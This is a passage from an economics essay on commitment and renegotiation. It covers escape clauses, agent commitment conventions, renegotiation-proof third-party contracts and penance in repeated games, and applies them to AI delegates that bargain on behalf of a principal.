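Monetary economics has a well-known design of this type, called an escape clause. A government appoints an inflation-averse central banker of the kind Rogoff proposed, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts a loss for doing so. After a small shock, dismissal isn't worth the loss, so the banker can keep inflation low. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth it, so the banker avoids it by setting the policy the government wants. A principal could similarly keep the power to overrule its delegate, as long as using it brings a loss large enough to rule it out on ordinary days.

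### Rules for dropping commitments among software agents

Computer scientists were working on a cooperative version of this problem by 1990, while designing software agents that had to rely on one another's plans. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) describes a committed agent as one that keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that it never will, or that its reason for pursuing the goal no longer holds.

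If applied carelessly to a threat, these conditions would release the delegate as soon as anyone defied the threat. If the delegate's goal is to get the high split, a final low offer makes that goal impossible, so the conditions allow the delegate to drop it. The delegate has to commit instead to the act of refusing low splits, which it can still do after a low offer.

Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, also argue that agents should commit to actions, but their reason is that an agent controls what it does and not how things turn out. For them, an agent is faithful to a commitment if it follows a policy that was good enough when it made the commitment. A robot that promises to open a gate with 70 percent probability may try a faulty switch and fail without breaking its commitment. This standard is fixed when the agent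 makes the promise, much like the question of what the principal would have wanted beforehand.

Durfee and Singh worry most about letting an agent drop a commitment because its goal is no longer worth pursuing. They ask whether an agent should be free to abandon its partners because it has found something slightly better to do. Dropping commitments too readily "obviates their predictive value for cooperation". A promise to act unless something better comes up is therefore worthless, and so is a threat to refuse low splits unless accepting would be better.

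They handle foreseen costs by including them in the promise. In one version of their example, opening the gate is worth 3 to a human user, but the robot has an even chance of meeting a crowd on the way. Going through the crowd would cost the robot about 5, while turning aside costs about 0.8. The extra cost is more than the gate is worth, so the robot does better to promise that it will open the gate with probability one half, and then open it only if the way is clear. The user can plan around that number. Similarly, a counterparty that knows the delegate yields in one negotiation out of five can still have good reason to make a high offer.

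Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, distinguishes a commitment from its *convention*, the rules for when to reconsider it and what to do then. Under one sample convention, an agent that drops a commitment must tell every agent whose work depends on it, and also tells those with a weaker interest if communication capacity allows. Jennings thinks both sides should ideally know which convention applies. Commitments should be fairly stable but not irrevocable, and the right balance depends on how fast things change. Jennings describes experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did better than more cautious ones at every rate of change tested. But more sophisticated conventions became considerably more useful in fast-changing and uncertain environments.

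The duty to notify matters because agents can find things out privately. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers, one leading the other home. If either may quietly leave once the trip seems finished or hopeless, each has to wonder what the other's every turn or stop means, and the convoy can break up even though nothing has gone wrong. In their theory, a driver who learns that the trip is over must make sure the other knows it too, and neither may quit merely on suspicion.

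This duty needs some adjustment in bargaining. The drivers both benefit from sharing what they know, but a counterparty that hears about the cash shortage before making its offer will offer less. In the example, early notice would reduce the principal's average from 3.4 units to 3.2, so notice after the deal is safer. If the delegate then shows an auditor that the emergency was real, later counterparties have less reason to suspect it of inventing emergencies.

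### Writing the exception

For the firm that may run short of cash, an instruction with an exception might read:

> Refuse every low split unless the firm's bank balance that morning is less than this week's payroll and the counterparty did not cause the shortfall. Rely only on the bank's own statement. If you accept, the firm pays 2 units to a charity named in advance. Do not mention the balance before the deal. Send the statement to the auditor afterwards. This instruction ends on 31 March.

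The first sentence commits the delegate to an act rather than a result, so a low offer alone can't release it. The exception depends on a fact with a definite threshold. A condition like "if the firm urgently needs the money" would leave the delegate to decide what counts as urgent just when accepting looks best. The principal should choose the threshold by how often it expects the exception to apply, since the threat stops working if the delegate uses the exception more than a third of the time, including by mistake.

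The condition about the counterparty matters because a counterparty may try to trigger an exception. A customer that knows a cash shortage will release the delegate could pay its earlier bills late to cause one. The rule about evidence protects against a delegate that persuades itself there is an emergency and a counterparty that feeds it false evidence of one. The end date makes the instruction less likely to outlast its purpose. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one form of escape clause that lets both sides drop a commitment, regardless of the state of the goal.

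This clause covers an expensive refusal but not the price cap, because nobody can list the facts they have failed to foresee. Halac and Yared similarly argue that government budget rules cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. The principal could add a general exception for cases where, for reasons outside the counterparty's control, refusing low splits could not have influenced any offer. Someone would have to judge whether a case qualifies, preferably an outsider who gains nothing if the delegate accepts. The principal would be a poor judge because by then it wants the 1 unit.

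## What happens if principal and delegate can rewrite the instruction later?

A firm can give its delegate a reason to refuse ordinary low splits by promising a third party, such as a charity, 2 units for each one the delegate accepts. But the charity gets nothing if the delegate refuses, so when a low split arrives, the firm can offer the charity half a unit to give up its claim. If the charity agrees, the delegate accepts the split, and the firm and the charity each end up with half a unit instead of nothing. A counterparty that expects this will offer the low split.

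The firm and the charity have *renegotiated*, meaning that after play had begun, they replaced their contract with one that both then preferred. Even a promise of 1,000 units from the firm would not have helped, because the charity would still get nothing by refusing and would do better to settle for half a unit.

Gerratana and Koçkesen explain why this holds in general. A contract with a third party can produce a new outcome only by making someone act, at some point, against the interests they would have without it. If the plan works, play must never reach that point, since otherwise the parties would be wasting money on purpose. If play does reach it, they can recover the waste by changing the contract. So only subgame-perfect outcomes survive unless there is a *friction*, the economists' term for anything that gets in the way of renegotiation.

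We can check this by working backwards through the four-unit bargain. After a high split, the principal wants to accept, and there is no reason for the contract to prevent this. After a low split, refusing leaves the principal and the third party with 0 between them, while accepting gives them 1. Whatever payments the contract requires, the two can share that extra unit so that both do better than under a refusal. They therefore renegotiate, and the delegate accepts. The counterparty foresees this and offers the low split.

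The firm and the charity could write a clause forbidding changes to their contract, but courts do not enforce such clauses, as Schmitz (2005) explains in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* Schmitz quotes Justice Cardozo's 1919 opinion: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Schmitz shows that enforcing these clauses, as some economists would like, could do harm.

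In Schmitz's model, an agent with no savings works for a principal over two rounds. Suppose success in a round is worth 10 to the principal, and effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. The principal would like to threaten to withhold the second-round bonus if the first round fails. But after a failure, offering a bonus of 2.5 for success raises the principal's expected second-round profit from 4 to 6 and also benefits the agent, so both would agree to drop the threat. If a court enforced the threat, the principal's expected total profit over the two rounds would be 0.4 higher, and the agent's expected total payoff would be 1 lower.

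The timing of a rewrite also matters. In Merzoni (2008), *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the owners of two competing firms can rewrite their managers' contracts before production starts. The contracts keep their strategic value if everyone learns the final terms before the managers choose how much to produce. They lose it if an owner can change one secretly, because that owner would go back to rewarding plain profit and the rival would expect this. Similarly, the principal in the four-unit bargain loses by being able to rewrite its contract after the counterparty makes an offer, but not by being able to rewrite it openly before then, when it still wants the threat to stand.

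### Private information

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that tries to keep a rival out of its market by signing a labour contract meant to keep output high if the rival enters. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will agree to cut output once the rival has entered, so the contract does not deter entry. But if either side has private information, output can stay high, because the two may be unable to agree on a cut that the informed side would not exploit.

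Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this with a small entry game in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, −1 if it enters and the firm fights, and 2 if it enters and the firm shares the market. Fighting is always worse for the firm than sharing. Suppose the difference is 1 if the firm's production costs are low and 3 if they are high. Only the firm learns its costs, and it does so after signing the contract.

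Suppose the contract makes the firm fight in both cases by charging it just over 3 units for sharing the market. Once the rival has entered, the firm offers the third party half a unit to drop the charge. Whatever the firm's costs are, the third party gains by agreeing, because it would collect nothing if the firm fought, so the threat fails.

Now suppose the charge is 2 units. A low-cost firm still fights, because sharing the market would save it 1 unit but incur the charge of 2. A high-cost firm shares the market and pays. If a low-cost firm offers half a unit for a waiver, the third party has to consider that a high-cost firm, which would otherwise pay 2, would make the same offer. If the third party suspects that the firm has high costs, it refuses and the contract stands. The rival then stays out if it thinks the chance that the firm has low costs is above two thirds.

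So only the threat with an exception survives. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that a credible commitment has to allow exceptions where keeping it would hurt most. In the four-unit bargain, an exception for emergencies already spared the principal a ruinous refusal. When the instruction can be rewritten, the exception also gives the third party something to lose by granting a waiver.

The third party gives up more by waiving a larger payment. In the earlier example, one negotiation in five is an emergency that makes a low split worth 10 units. Suppose the charity cannot tell which negotiations are emergencies. If the promised payment is 2 units, the charity expects an average of 0.4 units per negotiation, because the delegate accepts a low split only in emergencies. A charity that decides based on this average will accept half a unit for a waiver. If the promised payment is 6 units, the delegate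 still accepts only in emergencies, but the charity now expects 1.2 units. The firm would never pay more than 1 unit for a waiver on an ordinary day, so the charity refuses. The firm loses 6 units in each emergency, but it could recover this cost by selling the claim to an investor in advance instead of giving it to a charity.

The smaller payment could also work in Gerratana and Koçkesen's solution, because they allow the third party to suspect the worst of anyone who asks for a waiver. The theory permits that suspicion but doesn't require it, so a principal that wants a dependable commitment should probably choose the larger payment.

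*Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) extends the analysis to a wide class of games in which players have private information. If the counterparty can see the contract, the second mover gets the best payoff available from any plan that survives renegotiation and that it would follow given what it knows. If the counterparty cannot see the contract, good outcomes remain possible but are not guaranteed.

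Debt contracts can survive for similar reasons. A firm with large debts may compete more aggressively, so borrowing can serve as a commitment. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, find that renegotiation may undo this commitment if everyone has the same information, but generally does not if some parties have private information. They describe debt contracts that still work as commitments because the parties never renegotiate all of the debt away.

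Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study two principals whose agents have private information. Each principal announces a contract publicly, but principal and agent can always rewrite it in secret. Caillaud and colleagues find that the announcements can still influence the other side, and that in their model this happens only because renegotiation is possible. The effect depends on how each agent's best action changes with the other agent's action, and on whether a principal gains or loses directly from what the opposing agent does.

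### A third party that cannot see the offer

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2012), in *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, found another friction, which can arise even if the principal has no private costs or needs. The third party learns whether the principal's side accepted, but not what the counterparty offered. For example, a property owner may know that an agent has sold a house without knowing the price. Payments can then depend on whether the offer was accepted, but not on its terms.

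Let δ be the smallest expected payment for which the third party will sign. The principal promises to pay it δ after an acceptance and δ − 1 after a refusal. If δ is less than 1, the third party pays the principal 1 − δ after a refusal.

| Offer | Answer | Third party gets | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accept | δ | 3 − δ |
| High | Refuse | δ − 1 | 1 − δ |
| Low | Accept | δ | 1 − δ |
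| Low | Refuse | δ − 1 | 1 − δ |

The contract works as follows:

1. After a high split, accepting is 2 units better for the principal than refusing, so it accepts.
2. After a low split, both answers leave the principal with 1 − δ, so it is willing to refuse. A gap between the two payments of more than 1 and less than 3 would make refusing strictly better, and the principal would still accept high splits.
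3. The principal might try to rewrite the contract after a low split, for instance by offering δ − 0.5 for permission to accept. If the third party knew about the low split, it would agree, since it would otherwise get only δ − 1.
4. But the third party doesn't know. If the counterparty actually offered a high split, the existing contract will pay the third party δ, and the rewrite would cost it half a unit. A principal with a high offer would also like this discount, so the request proves nothing.
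5. The third party expected a high split and rejects anything below δ. Paying δ or more gives the principal no reason to accept a low split.
6. The counterparty expects the principal to refuse a low split and offers a high one.

The principal ends up with 3 − δ, which is more than the 1 unit it would get without a contract if δ is below 2. The third party might object that a mistake could leave it with less than δ. The principal can then pay δ after a refusal and δ + 1 after an acceptance. This still deters low offers but leaves the principal with only 2 − δ, so it is worthwhile only if δ is below 1.

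Step 5 is most plausible if low offers are rare. Suppose half of all counterparties offer the low split regardless. To give the third party δ on average, with a gap of 1 between the two payments, the principal would have to pay δ + 0.5 after an acceptance and δ − 0.5 after a refusal. After a low split, the principal could then propose a flat payment of δ + 0.25. This exceeds the third party's average, so a third party that infers nothing from the request will agree, and the threat fails.

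A wider gap between the payments solves this problem. If the payments are δ + 1.25 and δ − 1.25, the third party still receives δ on average, and the principal still refuses low splits and accepts high ones. After a low split, the principal would now want to rewrite the contract only for a flat payment below δ − 0.25, which the third party would reject. When half of the offers are low, any gap between 2 and 3 protects the contract in this way.

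This obstacle to renegotiation disappears if someone can later prove what the counterparty offered. The principal could then propose to pay δ − 0.5 if the offer turns out to have been low and δ if it was high, and the third party could safely accept without knowing the offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen therefore assume that the offer stays unverifiable even after the game ends.

Keeping the third party ignorant doesn't protect every threat. Gerratana and Koçkesen contrast the bargain with the battle of the sexes, a game we can retell as a choice between two technical standards. The counterparty chooses first. If both sides choose standard A, the counterparty gets 2 and the principal gets 1. If both choose B, the counterparty gets 1 and the principal gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The principal would like to commit to B whatever the counterparty does, because the counterparty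 would then choose B too.

Suppose a contract makes the principal choose B whatever the counterparty chooses, and pay the third party δ when it does. The counterparty chooses A anyway. The principal then proposes to pay δ + 0.5 whichever standard it adopts. The third party doesn't know what the counterparty chose, but it agrees because the new contract pays it half a unit more than the old one in either case. The principal switches to A and ends up with 0.5 − δ instead of −δ.

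In the bargain, the principal plans to refuse one offer and accept the other, so the third party's payment under the old contract depends on an offer it cannot see, and it has to worry that a rewrite will cost it money. In the standards game, the principal plans to do the same thing whatever the counterparty does, so the third party does not have this worry. A hidden offer can therefore protect a threat to punish low offers and reward high ones from being rewritten, but it cannot protect a threat to ignore what the counterparty does.

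Many economic games resemble the bargain in this respect. For example, in a market where one firm chooses its output and a second firm responds, the second firm may benefit from a contract even if it can renegotiate. But Gerratana and Koçkesen show that in a version of the bargain with many possible offers, renegotiable contracts can support every offer, including the lowest, so such a contract makes a better outcome possible for the principal but doesn't guarantee it.

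### Gains that the parties cannot share

A rewrite can also fail because one party would lose by it and the other cannot compensate them. *Commitment Value of Contracts under Renegotiation Constraints* (Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, 1993) studies contracts between parties who cannot freely transfer benefits to each other. In some of these games, contracts remain useful as commitments even though everyone can see the counterparty's move and the parties can renegotiate afterwards. In the four-unit bargain, the third party could be an association that wants its members to refuse low offers and will not take money for its consent, so offering it the extra unit from accepting would not persuade it.

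In *Credible Delegation*, Corts and Neher (2003) study firms that delegate decisions to other firms under contracts that outsiders cannot see or that the parties can renegotiate. They find that delegation is a credible commitment only if a firm delegates to several agent firms with separate owners. Each agent must then consider that the principal might renegotiate with the others, which limits the contracts it will accept. Several copies of one faithful delegate would not meet this condition, because they would all have the same goals.

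### Reconsideration by a faithful delegate

In all of these examples, the principal deals with someone who has their own interests. The example closest to an AI delegate is in Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, where a hired agent bargains for the principal, who can see the agent's answer but not the counterparty's offer. The two sides divide three units, and the principal's side gets 1 under a low split and 2 under a high one. The agent must hand over 2 units after accepting and half a unit after refusing, keeping any surplus and covering any shortfall.

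If a low split arrives, the agent loses 1 unit by accepting and half a unit by refusing, so it refuses. It could instead propose to accept and hand over 1 unit. Both would be better off, because the agent would break even and the principal would get 1 unit instead of a half. But an agent with a high offer could make the same proposal and keep the other unit. Because the principal cannot trust the agent, it rejects any proposal below 2 units, and the commitment survives.

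A faithful delegate keeps nothing for itself, so it has no reason to misreport the offer. If it asks for permission to accept a low split, a principal who knows the delegate is faithful and competent will believe it and agree. The delegate can predict this answer, so if it has the power to accept, it may see no need to ask.

A faithful delegate that privately reconsiders its instruction is in effect renegotiating without the usual obstacles. It knows what the counterparty offered and what its principal now wants, and it can change its mind in a moment. It doesn't have to persuade a second party or divide any gain with one, so its instruction is, if anything, easier to undo than a contract, which both parties must agree to change.

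The comparison applies to a delegate that judges its instruction by what the principal wants at the time. A delegate that treated the instruction as binding until the principal released it would be in a different position, because the principal would have to take part in any rewrite. Whether a delegate could have good reason to treat an instruction this way is a separate question.

### Frictions for AI delegates

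Suppose first that the principal is offline when the low split arrives. The principal's absence doesn't protect the commitment if the delegate can accept on its own authority, because the delegate can work out what the principal would want. It helps only if the delegate can't accept alone, for instance because any deal below 3 units needs the principal's signature. Schelling's purchasing agent was in a similar position.

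Even then, the counterparty can leave its low offer open until the principal comes back, so the absence helps only if the deal must close sooner. In the four-unit bargain, if the delay reduced the value of every deal by a tenth, the principal would still be 0.9 units better off giving in than refusing. Only a delay that destroys the whole value of the low split fully protects the threat.

Shorter delays may help more when the two sides bargain back and forth. In *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2001) consider a seller who uses an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its own contract, but this takes time. They show that this delay preserves part of the commitment, and that delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough. An AI delegate could message its principal almost instantly, so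 any useful delay would probably have to come from the principal. For example, a firm might require a board meeting or a fixed waiting period before it changes an instruction.

A second possible friction is that the principal cannot observe the talks. If it trusts the delegate, it can rely on the delegate's report, but even a faithful delegate can make mistakes. A counterparty might convince it that no better offer is available when holding firm would bring the high split. Suppose the delegate needs permission to accept a low split, and the principal thinks there is a chance *f* that the delegate's report is wrong in this way. Giving permission brings the principal 1 unit. Withholding it brings 3 units if the report is wrong and 0 if it is right, or 3*f* on average. The principal should therefore withhold permission only if *f* is above one third.

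This gives the principal a reason to hold firm, but only if the delegate is wrong more than a third of the time when it asks to give in. Few principals would want such a delegate to negotiate for them. Improving the delegate's judgment would also weaken the commitment, because the principal would have less reason to turn down its requests.

The principal may also be unable to verify the report. But an AI agent's negotiations can easily leave a complete written record, and a principal that can check the record doesn't need to trust the delegate. To rely on its own ignorance, the principal would have to give up access to the record during the talks and afterwards. It would then lose its best way of finding out whether the delegate had made a mistake or served someone else.

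The principal has a better option if it can involve an outside investor with money at stake. A faithful delegate wants the same thing as its principal, so for this purpose we can treat them as a single player. That player can sign Gerratana and Koçkesen's contract with the investor, who gets δ after an acceptance and δ − 1 after a refusal. The delegate then refuses low splits without needing a distorted objective, because the payments make refusing no worse for its principal than accepting, or strictly better if the investor's two payments differ by more than 1. The principal can also read every message in the negotiation, as long as the investor cannot.

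The difficulty is keeping the investor from learning what was offered. After a low offer, the principal wants to prove to the investor that it was low, so that the investor will agree to a rewrite. An unsigned transcript may not be convincing, since the principal could have altered it. But the counterparty also wants the deal to go through, because it gets 3 units if a low split is accepted and nothing if it is refused, so it would sign a copy of its offer for the investor to see.

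A contract with an exception for emergencies has a similar weakness. The charity with a 6-unit claim refuses to grant waivers because it can't tell an ordinary day from an emergency. But the firm could show it a bank statement with plenty of cash. The charity would then know that it will receive nothing if the delegate refuses, so it would accept half a unit to waive its claim. The same kind of evidence that lets an auditor confirm a real emergency can also let the firm prove there isn't one. The commitment survives only if the charity can't rely on such evidence until the deal has closed or the offer has expired.

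## Does a punishment survive if both sides would gain by calling it off?

Even if nobody rewrites the delegate's own contract, the two opponents can agree to drop a punishment. This matters most when they deal with each other repeatedly, since each side then cooperates partly because the other could retaliate later. But retaliation often hurts both sides, so once someone has cheated, both may prefer to skip the punishment.

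Suppose two firms trade every month through faithful delegates. Each delegate can cooperate, by sending goods of full quality, or defect, by sending poor ones. The payoffs, with firm 1's listed first, come from Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*:

| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Firm 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

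This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other firm does, a firm gets 1 unit more by defecting than by cooperating, so two firms that met only once would both defect.

A familiar way to sustain cooperation over many months is to threaten permanent defection. Both firms cooperate until one of them cheats, and then both defect forever. A firm that cheats gains 1 unit now and loses 2 in every later month, so the threat deters cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, as in the reputation example. The threat is also subgame perfect, because a firm cannot gain by cooperating while the other defects.

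If firm 1 cheats anyway, carrying out the threat leaves both firms with 0 every month, although they could get 2 by starting again. Farrell and Maskin see no reason for the firms not to start again, because if they thought cooperation was possible before the offence, they should still think so afterwards. But a firm that expects a fresh start gains 1 unit by cheating and loses nothing later, so the threat no longer deters cheating.

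### A test for threatened punishments

Farrell and Maskin turned this objection into a test. A plan for a repeated game covers every possible history, and the part that applies after a given history is a *continuation*. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* unless both players strictly prefer one of its continuations to another. A plan that punishes cheating with permanent defection fails the test, because both firms would prefer the continuation for a history without cheating.

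Threats can still pass the test. The continuation the players follow can depend on past conduct, as long as they would not both prefer a different one.

Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*, independently arrived at the same condition, which they call internal consistency. Both pairs of economists thought it too weak. A plan in which two firms defect every month whatever happens satisfies the condition, because it has only one continuation and so no other continuation to compare it with.

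They differ over what to add. Farrell and Maskin call a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium *strongly renegotiation-proof* if the players would never both prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium that passes this test, including one in which two patient firms compete on price. Bernheim and Ray propose a definition that some set of equilibria always meets. A set can survive even if a rival set offers both players something better, as long as the rival set is open to a similar challenge that leads back to the first. Farrell and Maskin doubt that players would always find this convincing, since the rival set may pass the same test.

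### A penance that pays the victim

In notes from 1983, Farrell conjectured that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1989) proved that it could, using punishments that benefit the victim. In a simple version, the offender cooperates for one month after the offence while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender defects during that month, the punishment starts over.

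The plan works if three conditions hold:

1. Cheating must not pay. A firm that cheats gets 3 this month and −1 next month, instead of 2 and 2. So 2 + 2δ must be at least 3 − δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3.
2. The offender must prefer doing penance to putting it off. Doing it now brings −1 this month and 2 next month. Defecting instead brings 0 this month, because the victim is defecting too, and −1 next month. So −1 + 2δ must be at least −δ, which again means δ ≥ 1/3.
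3. The victim must be willing to punish. Defecting brings it 3 and cooperating would bring it only 2, so it is.

The offender would like to skip the penance, but the victim would not. With a discount factor of one half, the present value of all the months to come is:

| From now on | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| One month of penance, then both cooperate | 1 | 5 |
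| Both defect for ever | 0 | 0 |

The victim would lose 1 unit if the penance were skipped, so it will not agree to skip it. No other sequence of moves would be better for both firms, so the plan passes both the weak test and the strong one. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), a short reply to van Damme, notes that cooperation in this game survives at exactly the same discount factors as it would without renegotiation.

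A penance can be so heavy that an offender won't do it. Suppose a player who cooperates with a defector loses 4 units instead of 1. The prospect of penance would then deter cheating at any discount factor of 1/6 or more. But an offender would do the penance only if its discount factor were at least 2/3, because by putting it off, the offender would avoid losing 4 units today.

A faithful delegate will carry out penance because doing so brings its principal 3 units instead of 2. The argument that such a delegate will back down assumes that carrying out the threat leaves the principal worse off, so it doesn't apply here. The delegate will punish without a distorted objective, a contract with a third party or even an instruction. A principal that wants a dependable threat should look for a punishment of this kind. For instance, a buyer could agree with its supplier that a bad shipment entitles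 the buyer to next month's goods at cost.

Farrell and Maskin's main theorem extends the idea to other two-player games. Patient players can sustain an outcome if each player can be punished in a way that leaves the offender worse off than usual, even if the offender responds as well as possible, and leaves the punisher at least as well off as usual. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, found a faulty step in the proof, but the conditions are correct. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that in almost every two-player game, patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both.

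### Games in which punishing is costly

Some agreements fail because punishing a violation would leave the punisher worse off. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms choose how much to produce and could divide the monopoly profit between them. If they couldn't renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any division that gives each of them something, but when they can, each needs more than a ninth of the profit. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that the other could punish it only by flooding the market, which would cut the punisher's own profit below its usual level. If the firms compete on price instead, each needs almost a third.

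Farrell and Maskin also describe a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss or a tie is worth 0. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. But a player under punishment can always get at least as much as the punisher, so no punishment passes the test. The only outcome that survives is that of random play, which gives each player an average of 1/3.

A punishment can still work if the punisher loses nothing by carrying it out. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006), describes a lender who can direct a borrower's loan to a good or a bad project and earns the same interest either way. The lender can credibly threaten to switch to the bad project, and the threat supports larger loans when more rounds remain. But the bad project can absorb only a limited amount of money. Once loans exceed that amount, switching would cost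 the lender interest, so the threat fails and lending drops back to the amount that the borrower would repay without it. If the game has many rounds, lending can break down periodically.

Refusing a low offer in the four-unit bargain hurts both sides. The delegate has no other way to punish the counterparty, and there is no later round in which the counterparty could make amends. The two sides can call the punishment off without negotiating, because the delegate only has to accept the offer.

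However, the principal may be able to change the game. If a second buyer will pay 1.5 units, refusing the low split is better than accepting it, so the delegate needs no commitment to refuse. A reputation can also survive if each counterparty is new, because the current one cannot agree on behalf of later ones to overlook what the delegate did.

### Disputes about the definition

Bernheim and Ray write that the right definition is clear for games with a fixed number of rounds, where players can reason backwards from the last one, but that games without an end raise "serious conceptual difficulties". Ray's notes explain one of these difficulties, that a set of outcomes can pass the weak test and still undermine itself. If the players expect future outcomes to come from this set, they may be able to use the better ones as rewards and the worse ones as punishments, and so support something that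 both prefer to parts of the set.

Economists have not settled whether a punishment survives if both sides would gain by calling it off. Frug and Gavan (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, study an adviser who gradually learns about a decision and reports to the person who must make it. A definition in the tradition of Bernheim and Ray gives an answer for this game with any finite number of rounds, but none if the game has no last round.

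Other critics question whether an offender would get a fresh start. In Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players are likely to distrust the promises of someone who has cheated. In the trading example, the victim might reject a fresh start because it expects firm 1 to cheat again, so a punishment that hurts both firms could last. Rabin finds that distrust allows much more cooperation in some games than the 1989 definitions do, but rules out efficient outcomes in others, even for very patient players.

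Farrell and Maskin describe another possibility, from work by Asheim, in which either player can always insist on going back to the original plan. Suppose two players agree to skip a punishment that hurts them both. One could then cheat and insist on the original plan. Both players violated that plan by skipping the punishment, and the plan has no penalty for when both violate it at once, so the cheat goes unpunished. A player who foresees this will refuse to skip the punishment.

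*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, assumes that players have equal bargaining power. Under its definition, a player can object to a very low payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement would never leave anyone so badly off. An offender could therefore object to a penance harsher than is needed to sustain cooperation, even if the victim profits from it.

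Which view fits two AI delegates probably depends on how much an offence reveals about the offender. The victim has good reason to distrust the other delegate's next promise if that delegate cheated deliberately, but not if a shipment went wrong by accident.

### Delegates that can talk at any time

Slow communication partly protects punishments that hurt both sides. Suppose both firms defect until they arrange a fresh start. If arranging it takes one month, a cheat gains 1 unit and loses 2 a month later, so the delay deters cheating when the discount factor is at least 1/2. If it takes two months, the threshold falls to about 0.37. But AI delegates could agree on a fresh start within seconds, before either firm sends its next shipment. A cheat would then gain at any discount factor below 1. Penance does not depend on delay, because the victim has no reason to accept a fresh start, however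 quickly the proposal arrives.

Calling off a punishment also has benefits, especially if the offence was a mistake. If a good shipment looks like a bad one once in fifty months, punishing with permanent defection will end a profitable relationship after about four years. A month of penance lowers the two firms' combined payoff by only 2 units, and a fresh start doesn't lower it at all.

Penance gives a delegate a reason to invent offences, because it can collect 3 units instead of 2 by punishing. A faithful delegate would invent them if it expected its principal to get away with it. Communication can help if the delegates can show each other evidence. Genesove and Mullin, in *Rules Communication and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of a sugar-refining cartel's weekly meetings. The refiners used the meetings to decide whether anyone had cheated and to avoid mistaking innocent acts for cheating.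 Some refiners did cheat, but the others' retaliation was limited.

Among people, talking after an offence does not seem to destroy cooperation. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* by Cooper and Kühn (2014), pairs of subjects played a two-round pricing game. If both charged a high price in the first round, each earned 60, but one who undercut the other could earn 114. The only punishment large enough to deter this was for both to charge the low price in the second round, earning 30 each instead of a possible 120. Theory predicts that subjects who can chat between the rounds will agree to drop this punishment, and so will not cooperate in the first round.

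In fact, cooperation was more common than when subjects could chat only before the game. The subjects did try to avoid punishing, and monetary punishments were weaker than in any other version with communication. But victims also reproached the cheats often and with "great enthusiasm". Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches punished the cheats at little cost to the victims. A faithful delegate whose principal cares only about units would not mind a reproach, so the theory may describe such delegates better than it describes people. Cooperation in this experiment meant fixing prices, so in a real market customers would gain if it broke down.

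If the firms can pay each other, even penance is open to renegotiation. Compared with a month of cooperation, penance costs the offender 3 units and brings the victim only 1. Both would be better off if the offender paid the victim something between 1 and 3 units and they went straight back to cooperating. But a payment of *P* units, made one month after the offence, deters cheating only if δ*P* is at least 1, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is one half, *P* must be at least 2. If the victim's delegate settles for 1.5, the other firm gains by cheating and then paying.

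Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, prove that cooperation can survive when players can pay each other. If the players are patient and have enough money, a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists, and with very patient players it wastes almost nothing. In the efficient equilibria they construct, an offender typically pays a fine and also endures a period of unfavourable treatment. In the trading example, the victim's delegate would have to refuse anything less than 2 units, although 1.5 is already better for its principal than the penance. A faithful delegate has reason to do this only if it expects that settling for less would lead to more cheating later.

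## Does it help to tell the delegate that the commitment is what the principal wants?

Most of the remedies so far depend on something outside the delegate, such as a third party with money at stake or a later deal worth protecting. A principal could try something simpler. It could tell its delegate to refuse every low split in the four-unit bargain, and add that it wants this commitment kept even if accepting looks better when the time comes. A faithful delegate does what its principal wants, so it seems the delegate should now refuse.

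Whether this *commitment instruction* works depends on whether the delegate treats it as evidence about the principal's preferences, as an order, or as a penalty to count against accepting.

### The instruction as evidence

Suppose the delegate uses the instruction as evidence of what its principal will prefer when a low split arrives. One principal in five values keeping its word at 2 units, so refusing is worth 2 to it and accepting is worth 1. The others care only about units, so refusing is worth 0 to them. The delegate doesn't know which kind of principal it has.

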